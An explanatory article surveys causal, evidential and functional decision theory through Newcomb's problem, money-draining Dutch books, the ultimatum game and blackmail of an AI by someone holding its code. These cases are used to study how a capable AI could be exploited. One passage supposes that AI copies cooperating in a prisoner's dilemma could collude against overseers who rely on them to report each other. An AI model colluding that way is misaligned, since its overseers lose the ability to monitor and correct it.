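# How a Mistaken Decision Theory Could Lead a Powerful AI to Catastrophe

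## What is an agent's decision theory, and what would it mean for it to be mistaken?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses among options based on its beliefs and goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An agent's own decision theory is the rule that connects its beliefs and goals to its choices. A few agents could write their rule down, but in most it shows only in the pattern of what they do. Work on the subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, but according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decades of debate over a handful of strange cases have produced no consensus on which theory captures rational behaviour.

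In the strange cases, someone else has predicted the agent's choice or reasons just as the agent does, so the choice is correlated with events it does not cause. People rarely face such cases in a pure form, but computer programs could face them often, because anyone who has a program's code can copy it or run it to see what it will do. Some AI safety researchers therefore worry that a very capable AI with a bad rule for these cases could give in to threats that a better rule would have prevented, or commit itself to a disastrous course of action.

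The theories in dispute all evaluate an option by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives the example of a patient who has one of two illnesses and a choice of two medicines. The first medicine is worth 9 to the patient if they have illness one and 3 if they have illness two, while the second is worth 0 and 10. A patient who is 40% confident of illness one calculates 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 for the first medicine and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the second, and so takes the second. The theories agree here because taking a medicine neither changes which illness the patient already has nor gives any clue to it, but they can disagree when the choice itself is a clue.

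Three theories matter most for what follows. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write them in a common notation, where $U$ is the agent's utility, $D$ its decision and $d$ one of the options:

- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the option whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d)]$, where $do$ means reaching in and setting the decision to $d$ while everything the decision does not cause stays as it was.
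- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the option you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d]$, an ordinary conditional expectation, so that the choice counts as evidence like any other fact.
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$, where $\tilde{D}$ is the rule that produces the decision.

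Agents following CDT or EDT also take into account what they have observed when they choose. An FDT agent is updateless, meaning it follows the plan that looked best before it made the observation. CDT is the standard theory in academic philosophy. FDT is much newer and belongs to a family of theories that supporters call logical decision theory. Its main statement is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

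### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous of the strange cases in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that was right 99% of the time in the past has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing, and it has since left.

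A CDT agent cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so it uses the same probability q that the million is there for both choices. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent takes both boxes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a companion argument that some people find even more compelling. If you knew what was in the box, you would want the extra $1,000 whether or not the million was there. If you already know what you would choose with better information, it seems perverse to choose otherwise without it.

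An EDT agent treats its own choice as news. Learning that it had one-boxed would make it 99% confident of the million, and learning that it had two-boxed would make it 99% confident of an empty box. Kment's sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, and it would do so even if the predictor were far less than 99% accurate. If the forecast is right with probability a, whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected value of a × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − a × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value whenever a exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain.

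An FDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both correctly add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, though neither affects the other. The agent's decision procedure is like the sum. When the agent asks "what if this procedure ended in two-boxing?", it has to imagine that the predictor's copy of the procedure also ended in two-boxing, and that the box is therefore empty.

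In Newcomb's problem EDT and FDT are hard to tell apart, so Yudkowsky and Soares bring in the smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about its arteries. The CDT agent smokes, and so does the FDT agent, since the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning and would be there or not whatever the procedure concluded. (Some philosophers have refined EDT so that its followers smoke, but followers of those versions also two-box.)

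To reach both answers, an FDT agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output from the one it logically must give. No one has a satisfactory general account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their theory's main drawback compared with CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

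The other standard case involves an agent and its exact copy instead of a predictor. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each cares only about its own money and knows that the other reasons exactly as it does.

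Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. The CDT agent holds p fixed, since its choice has no effect in the other room. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent defects, the copy does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. The calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the box.

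The EDT agent cooperates because doing so is strong evidence that its copy cooperates too. The FDT agent cooperates because the same decision procedure determines the choice in both rooms, so either both cooperate or both defect. Each agent leaves with $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reject the CDT agent's answer in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, but they acknowledge that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. They reply that this comparison rests on outcomes that cannot happen. No fixed p between 0 and 1 describes a copy that is certain to match, and it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

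The case does not depend on perfect copies either. Soares and Fallenstein use a smaller table of payoffs (2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when the choices differ) and consider an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time. If the agent treats its own move as evidence of the opponent's, cooperation has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is well above the one in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is larger relative to the gain from cooperating.

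### Links that do not run through causes

In both cases the agent's choice and someone else's are correlated although neither causes the other, a relation called acausal dependence. In the dilemma it arises because two agents run the same procedure, and in Newcomb's problem because one party has a good model of the other. A predictor is any party that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, and it need not be superhuman or infallible. An agent is transparent if others can inspect or simulate its code or dispositions, which makes it easy to predict.

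Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" only for cases where two systems compute the same function, so a coincidental match is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a different colour for the one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. An EDT agent is less strict and counts any correlation that remains after it accounts for everything else it knows. A CDT agent ignores all of these links when it chooses.

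MacDermott and colleagues explain why the matter is more pressing for machines than for people. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracles that foresee their behaviour, but others can copy or examine an AI system's source code or model weights (the numbers that fix how it behaves). Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know a system's inner workings and can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. A prisoner's dilemma between the system and these programmers would be a Newcomb-like problem.

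### Dispositions instead of a written rule

The agents in these stories follow their theories by definition. By contrast, training adjusts a modern AI system's weights until its behaviour scores well, and nobody writes CDT or EDT into it. Its dispositions may fit one theory in some settings and another elsewhere. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that we can still speak of such a system's decision theory, because if it acts consistently with one theory within a particular domain, we can model it as following that theory there.

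Which decision theory best describes an agent will depend on details of training that engineers may have chosen without thinking about decision theory. For example, a program might face Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learn from its winnings. If after each round it compares what it won with what the other choice would have won with the same box contents, two-boxing will look better every time, and the program will drift towards acting like a CDT agent. If it instead repeats whichever choice has won more money on average, it will learn to one-box.

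Knowing the theories is also different from acting on them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation among large language models, uses a set of multiple-choice questions that separates the two. One attitude question asks what to do in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, where one copy chooses first but the other does not see the choice. Capability questions have definite answers. One asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. A model could answer every capability question correctly and still defect against its copy.

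### Three senses of "mistaken"

Critics who call a decision theory mistaken may be making any of three complaints, and the same choice can be subject to one but not another.

A decision theory is most plainly mistaken when following it makes the agent do worse by its own standards. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. A Maximin agent choosing between 1 unit of utility for sure and a gamble that gives 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if not will take the sure unit. If it is then offered 1 unit for sure or a gamble that gives 3 if it does not rain and 0 if it does, it will take the sure unit again and end up with 2. Gambling both times would have given it 3 whatever the weather, so Maximin led it to a pair of choices that was certain to do worse. The agent itself prefers 3 to 2, so we can see the mistake without appealing to a rival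 decision theory.

Pettigrew warns against making too much of one such case, since a rule that does badly there may do well elsewhere. He proposes applying each theory to the choice among decision theories and rejecting any theory that rules itself out. He notes that passing this test proves little, because a theory that permits everything would also pass.

A different complaint is that the agent breaks a plan it would have endorsed earlier. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing more to gain by paying. An EDT agent would not pay either, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only be news that it is $1,000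 poorer. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both. In the desert, either agent would gladly have signed a contract that forced it to pay. Each step is right by the theory's own standard at the moment of choosing, and the fault appears only from the earlier standpoint. Some causal decision theorists accept this, holding that it can be rational to bind yourself today and also rational, if nothing binds you, to do the opposite tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its own standard, its followers should stop using it as soon as they can.

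The remaining complaint is that the choice is wrong by a rival theory's standard. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the larger box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Faced with two full boxes, CDT and EDT agents take both, while an FDT agent takes only the million. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that most people who choose rationally will get only $1,000, while those who choose irrationally will get $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference in winnings shows that taking only the million is rational.

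The wealth that agents gain by following a decision theory is weaker evidence for that theory than it looks. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that the wealth of EDT agents in the ordinary Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because their success does not carry over to other cases. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, go further and argue that "winning" offers very little guidance on which theory to follow. Whether any test could settle the question is also disputed.

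In the original Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 denies having lost anything, because on that view the million was never available. Yet before the prediction, the same person would have signed a contract binding them to take one box. EDT and FDT agents would call two-boxing a mistake. So whether an AI lost a fortune through its decision theory may depend on which theory is used to judge the loss. The judgement holds whichever theory is right if the AI ends up certain to have less of what it wants than it could have had. But if the only objection is that an FDT agent would have acted differently, the judgement is only as strong as the case for FDT.

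An AI's makers may also consider its decision theory mistaken when the AI does not. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for safe AI have systems police one another, in the hope that each will report the others' misbehaviour. That hope relies on the systems defecting against each other. Copies that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma could also cooperate against their overseers, and by their own standards they would not have made a mistake.

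### From an error to a catastrophe

The dollars in these problems only stand for how much the agent values the outcomes, so the arithmetic is the same if the opaque box holds a peace settlement or most of a civilisation's resources. Large stakes can turn an error into a disaster. Errors are also worse when the loss is permanent. A trader who falls for a trick can learn from it, but an agent that has launched a weapon or made a promise it cannot revoke gets no second chance. The worst case is an agent that passes its defect on. If an AI designs its successors or runs as many copies at once, it may repeat one bad disposition wherever those successors or copies act, and the disposition may outlast any chance to correct it.

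*The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) includes several entries on this worry. One is philosophical error in designing an AI, such as giving it the wrong decision theory or the wrong prior (the probabilities it starts from before it takes in evidence). Another is bad acausal reasoning, which concerns agents the AI has no causal contact with. The AI might give in to extortion by such agents, or it might miss good bargains with them and fail to influence those it could have influenced. An entry added in February 2020 covers commitment races, in which AIs bind themselves too early or unwisely hesitate to do so. Dai wrote the original list of about twenty entries in a couple of hours and says that some overlap. The entries come without probabilities or supporting arguments, so they show that people who think about AI risk take these errors seriously, but not that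 the errors are likely.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could have a massive impact on the world, and that poor decisions at a critical juncture could be catastrophic. Testing the system beforehand would not give enough assurance, because it may meet situations its programmers never imagined. They cite a 2002 experiment that used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to try to evolve an oscillating circuit. Run on real hardware, the algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They conclude that designers need a theoretical understanding of why a given decision procedure should choose well in situations nobody has foreseen.

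The radio is good evidence that optimisation finds solutions outside the designer's model of the problem, but it is not direct evidence about Newcomb-like cases. Soares and Fallenstein do not estimate how often a real system would face such a case with high stakes. They were also writing about a decision procedure that programmers would build deliberately. Developers who train a system are in a weaker position, because they must first find out which decision theory, if any, its behaviour fits.

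## Can a causal decision theorist be drained of its resources by someone who predicts it?

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that the million was never available to them. That defence would fail in a case where an agent following CDT pays even though it could keep all its money by doing nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) built such a case, the Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

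A seller offers two boxes, A and B, for $1 each, and the buyer can take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. If she predicted that the buyer would take A, only B contains money, and if she predicted no purchase, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer wants as much money as possible on average and has no way to choose at random that the seller cannot foresee.

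Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it holds the $3. A box therefore returns 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and costs $1, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25 to the seller per purchase. EDT and FDT agents both do this calculation and decline to buy.

The CDT agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so the agent estimates how likely each box is to hold money without treating its choice as evidence of what the seller predicted. Let a, b and n be the probabilities that she predicted A, B and no purchase, which add up to 1. Box A holds money with probability b + n, and box B with probability a + n. These two probabilities add up to a + b + 2n = 1 + n, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of holding $3. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more, so at a price of $1 it expects to gain at least $0.50 and buys a box.

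Once the agent has paid, it knows which box it took, concludes that the box is probably empty, and values it at $0.75, as the seller does. It could have foreseen that it would regret the purchase. More experience would not help, because each purchase would still look like a good deal when the agent made it. Over a thousand purchases, it would lose about $250.

The seller can make money with less than 75% accuracy. She would be right half the time by guessing at random against a buyer who always buys, and any accuracy above 50% is enough if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 into the box she expects the buyer to leave. A buyer who follows CDT values at least one box at $1.01 or more, so he still pays, but his average return is 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.99.

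### A guaranteed loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a sequence of offers that costs a causal decision theorist money for certain, which philosophers call a Dutch book. They use a certain loss because a causal decision theorist could object that a loss on average proves little when the two sides disagree about how to work out averages. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows all of this but cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

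An agent that refuses on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday loses nothing, but the CDT agent pays the $0.20. On Monday it forecasts its own choice on Tuesday as it would any other event. It expects to buy a box that has a 25% chance of holding $3, so Tuesday is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and paying $0.20 to avoid that is cheaper. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and an EDT agent that knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay as well. The agent pays because it foresees a bad purchase on Tuesday that it cannot otherwise prevent.

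Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar result by another route in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. Demski starts from a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted which city the agent will be in and is waiting there. The agent can stay or run. A CDT agent ends up equally inclined to do either and gives itself an even chance of escaping. Suppose it can combine either choice with a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts. Once it has acted, it treats its own action as evidence and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers it half a unit for a promise to pay 3 units if it survives, and the agent accepts because it doesn't expect to have to pay. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent is half a unit poorer whether it lives or dies. Knowing about the second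 deal in advance does not stop it from taking the first, because the bookmaker will offer the second either way.

Demski has since replaced this argument with a more general one. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet just before it acts and buys the bet back at half price as it acts. This works whenever CDT and EDT put different values on an action, as long as the agent gives that action some chance. The smaller the chance, the smaller the loss, so an agent that is certain it will two-box in Newcomb's problem can disagree with EDT about one-boxing without losing money. Demski concluded that causal and evidential estimates ought to agree, but was unsure how much weight Dutch books deserve.

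### How causal decision theorists can reply

Some causal decision theorists think an agent should not act on its first estimate, but should keep deliberating until its beliefs about what it will do give it no further reason to change. If it leans towards box A, that is a sign that the seller predicted A, so B looks better, and if it then leans towards B, A looks better. Here the agent settles when it thinks it is equally likely to take either box. Each box then still has at least an even chance of holding $3, so buying still looks profitable and the agent still has to pick one. If it breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, the seller can predict the rule and the agent loses as before.

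A stricter test is whether an option is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you know you will choose it. None of the three options passes. An agent that knew it would buy one box would prefer the other, and an agent that knew it would buy nothing would think both boxes were probably full and want to buy one. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that an agent that reconsiders whenever its choice stops looking best might never finish deliberating.

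An agent that can randomise does better. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin that the seller cannot predict, it will find $3 half the time and gain an average of $0.50 per round from her. But CDT never positively recommends the coin, because a random pick cannot look better to the agent than whichever box it rates higher. The agent will consider tossing only when it is exactly indifferent between the boxes, and an extra cent always placed in box A may be enough to end the indifference.

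The seller can respond to coin tossing by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts it, but a CDT agent that suspects this may buy nothing and keep its money. The seller does better if she can see the agent toss a coin and then empty the boxes. Tossing would then cause a loss, so the CDT agent will not toss and faces the original problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that detecting a coin toss is no less realistic than predicting a choice.

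An agent could instead make a habit of refusing such offers. CDT as usually stated does not allow this, since one box always seems worth more than its price, so the agent would have to change how it handles risk or uncertainty. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) shows that in some closely related cases CDT recommends the risky option only to agents that are indifferent to risk. In the Adversarial Offer, the agent would have to turn down an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, as a cautious person might. But a more accurate seller can offer a bigger prize. If she is right 99% of the time, she can put $90 into a box and pay out, on average, only $0.90 for each dollar she takes. An agent cautious enough to refuse an even chance of $90 for $1 would refuse almost every gamble worth taking.

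A more targeted change is to let the agent hold several probability estimates at once, such as one on which A is probably empty and another on which B is, and value each box by the estimate least favourable to it. Neither box then looks worth buying, so the agent declines both, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this as an example of the substantial change that CDT would need. However, an agent that judges everything by the worst case can turn down both sides of a bet even when one of them must pay out, as Pettigrew's Maximin agent did with its two bets on rain.

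On Monday in the Dutch book, the agent pays not to hear the offer. This cuts its loss from $0.25 to $0.20, but the seller can come back with another offer next week. The agent would do better if on Tuesday it followed the plan it would have chosen for itself on Monday. Buying nothing is better than paying $0.20, so it would refuse both times and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this version policy-CDT, and point out that it makes no difference to the original Adversarial Offer, where the agent makes only one decision.

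Policy-CDT can also make important choices depend on trivial events. Suppose an agent chooses on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of policy-CDT, the agent should take one box, because on Thursday it would have wanted to commit to doing so. If it had not faced the peppermint choice, it would have had no decision to make before the scan, and it should take both boxes.

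Another objection is that the set-up is unfair. Anyone can design a game that pays people simply for following one theory rather than another, and Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that such games prove nothing. But those games do not generally make an agent lose money when it could walk away with what it brought, as this one does. A further objection is that the seller knows more than the buyer, which a proper Dutch book does not allow. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer.

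A defender might also say that agents change their minds over time under every theory. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would bind itself beforehand to take one box, but later takes both. An EDT agent also changes its mind when the boxes are transparent. In both cases an intervening event explains the change, since the predictor makes the forecast or the agent sees what is in the boxes. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses this sequence alongside another awkward one that Gallow published in the same year.

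Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. Causal decision theorists may disagree, since Spencer writes in *An argument against causal decision theory* that earlier counterexamples mostly failed to convince them. But the opt-out version meets the strictest standard for calling a decision theory mistaken, because the agent is certain to end up with less money than it could have had, and it values money exactly as its critics do.

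### Splitting ten dollars

A CDT agent can also do badly in a deal that benefits both sides. In the ultimatum game, two players have one chance to divide $10. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

Arbital's online reference entry *Ultimatum Game* works through the game for each theory, with offers in whole dollars. A CDT responder accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer that knows this offers $1. If the CDT agent is instead the proposer and the responder follows an updateless form of logical decision theory, the responder reasons that the proposer has modelled it, so its policy for answering offers affects which offer it gets. It therefore refuses anything below $9. The proposer sees that any offer under $9 would earn it nothing and that $9 would leave it with $1, so it offers $9.

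If the players can divide the money to the cent, the responder can refuse any offer below $9.99. The proposer then gets nothing if it offers $9.98 and $0.01 if it offers $9.99, so it offers $9.99 and gives up 99.9% of the gains.

This works only if the responder knows that the proposer will give in to a fixed policy and the proposer knows that the responder will stick to it. The CDT agent's calculation is correct if the responder's policy is simply a fact about the world, but it leaves out that the responder adopted the policy because it foresaw that calculation. If the proposer could be relied on not to give in, the responder would have had no reason to hold out. Arbital suggests that the proposer might offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. A responder that insisted on $9 would average $4.50, less than the $5 from an even split.

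Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a similar rule for responders. They would accept an even split, and accept lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. For instance, they would accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer would get about $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. Nobody has derived a rule like this from first principles, so it is not clear what two logical decision theorists would do if they met.

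Switching from CDT to EDT protects an agent from the box seller but does not help here. Once an EDT responder sees a $1 offer, refusing would only indicate that it will end up with less money, so it accepts. As a proposer, it gives in to the stubborn responder just as a CDT agent does.

People do not play this way. In one set of results that Arbital cites, responders accepted $5 offers 96% of the time and $1 offers only 20% of the time. Their willingness to turn down money protects them from low offers, because a proposer would keep an average of 0.96 × $5 = $4.80 by splitting evenly and only 0.2 × $9 = $1.80 by offering $1.

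Unlike the buyer of boxes, the CDT agent in this game never ends up poorer than it started, but it gives up nearly all of its share of the gains from cooperating. An AI whose future depended mainly on bargains with equally capable counterparts would lose a lot this way, and a counterpart that could threaten what the AI already had might take more.

### Why a very capable agent might keep the weakness

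In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper argues that an agent clever enough to be dangerous might still buy the boxes. Casper uses "Achilles heel" for a weakness with four properties: design or training can introduce it, it persists, it causes failures in rare situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. The Achilles heel hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system could have such a weakness and make obviously bad decisions when an adversary sets up the right situation. Evidence that developers could rarely or never build systems at or above human level with these weaknesses would refute the hypothesis.

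CDT agrees with its rivals in most situations, so a long record of good decisions would not reveal its flaw. Greater intelligence would not remove the flaw either. A CDT buyer can forecast its own losses as well as the seller can, but its decision rule excludes that forecast when it chooses a box.

In Casper's version, the game repeats. Before each round, a predictor with the agent's source code puts a $1 debt in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. A CDT agent calculates that the expected values of the two boxes add up to $2, so at least one is worth $1 or more. It picks that one and loses $1 every time. Casper describes the agent as first agreeing to play and then picking a box. But if those were separate decisions, a CDT agent would reason as it does on Monday in the Dutch book, foresee the loss, and decline to play. The trap works only if the agent has to decide whether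 to play and which box to take in a single step.

Casper also doubts that most of these weaknesses would survive if an agent built its own successors. Almost any useful decision theory will recommend a replacement when an agent uses it to choose which theory to follow, although philosophers dispute whether CDT's replacement would escape exploitation altogether. The paper analyzes known dilemmas and reports no experiments on systems with these weaknesses, so it shows that the hypothesis is coherent but not how often real systems would fit it.

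### What it would take to drain a real agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives away a million dollars and gets nothing back, so hardly anyone would have a reason to set up the game. The box seller makes a profit, so people would have a reason to look for rich and predictable CDT agents if any existed.

The seller would need to predict the agent better than chance. This is plausible for people, who are fairly predictable. One rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is much easier to predict, because anyone with its source code can do so perfectly. A contributor to *When is CDT Dutch bookable*, a forum discussion of Demski's argument, objects that the scheme needs a mind-reader and that most CDT agents would not let anyone read their minds.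 On that view, an AI's main protection would be to keep its code and weights secret.

The same contributor proposes a scheme that needs no mind-reader. A bookmaker gathers many CDT agents and has them bet on a game in which each must guess what the majority will do. Because they reason alike, they make the same guess and the same bet, and they keep losing to the bookmaker. They might eventually adapt, but only after the bookmaker had made a lot of money. Keeping any one agent's code secret would not help much, and large numbers of near-identical copies are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people.

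An agent that loses $0.25 per purchase would have to make four million purchases to lose $1 million. The seller could take the money faster by charging $1 million per box, but she would then have to put $3 million in at least one box, and an agent that is more cautious at higher stakes might refuse to buy.

The agent also has to keep meeting the seller. A CDT agent that considers in advance whether to deal with her will expect to lose $0.25 each time, so it will avoid her if it can do so for free. She can keep making money only if she can present the boxes without warning or charge the agent for staying away.

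Finally, a powerful agent may break the rules. Casper raises this as a problem for anyone hoping to contain a dangerous AI with bad bets, since the AI might simply take the money. The seller of the bets has the same problem. The CDT agents most at risk are those whose counterparts have a copy of their code, control the terms on which they meet, and are strong enough to enforce the rules.

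## When can a real adversary extort an agent, and does any decision theory prevent it?

Extortion means threatening to harm someone unless they pay, when carrying out the threat would also hurt the extortionist. Any victim would see this as a bad deal and accept it only to avoid something worse, whereas the box seller made money because each of her deals looked good to the buyer.

In an example from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Each wants only to maximize their own expected wealth.

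If Alice intends to carry out the threat, she gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he refuses. Let p be the probability that he pays. Threatening him is worth p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $500 to her, which is positive only if p is above one third. She will therefore leave Bob alone if she predicts that he is less likely than that to pay.

Once Alice has threatened Bob, he can pay $1,000 or refuse and risk losing $10,000. Paying costs him less on average if the chance that she presses the button is above 10%. In that case he would rather pay, even though he would like Alice to expect him to refuse.

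Alice's threshold depends on how much she could gain and lose. If the button destroyed $5,000 of her own money instead of $500, she would need to be more than five-sixths sure that Bob would pay. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener could gain more than she could lose, the demand is less than half of the threatened harm, and carrying out the threat hurts the victim more than it hurts her. These rules of thumb are unproven, but they fit some familiar cases. In the Cold War, neither side could sensibly have demanded money by threatening a nuclear attack, because the other would have retaliated.

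Bob must also believe that Alice will follow through. After he refuses, pressing the button would only cost her another $500. If she follows CDT and nothing binds her, she will not press it, so Bob can ignore her threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares her to the hitchhiker in the desert, who could not sincerely promise to pay the driver. To extort a victim who understands this, a CDT agent needs a reputation to protect or a device that carries out the threat automatically.

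### Blackmail with a stolen copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has such a device. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher known for honesty gets hold of its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

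If the AI follows CDT, it pays, because the virus is already out and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release the virus. A CDT agent that considers this before anyone steals its code will pay to bind itself to refuse, so the researcher would then steal the code of an agent that refuses.

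In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code, and the AI has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Both of them know this. If the original code would lead the AI to use that chance to commit itself to refusing, the researcher can work this out from the stolen copy and will leave the AI alone.

But the CDT agent does not bind itself to refuse. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on what the stolen copy would do, which the AI can no longer affect. If the copy would refuse, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the AI does now. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus, and an AI that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The AI concludes that binding itself can only hurt. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even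 pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Since the stolen copy reasons in the same way, the researcher correctly forecasts that the AI will pay.

An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the original case but pays in this one, because it considers only what its choice can cause, and the theft has already happened. An FDT agent treats its own choice and the copy's choice as the output of one procedure, so it commits to refusing, and the researcher leaves it alone.

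The AI's developers could also repair it too late. Suppose they change a leaked system so that it refuses to pay, but the researcher does not find out. The researcher still expects the system to pay, based on the old code, and releases the virus. The system refuses, and each side loses $150 million. The repair protects the system only if the people who have the old code learn about the change and believe it is real.

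### A letter about termites

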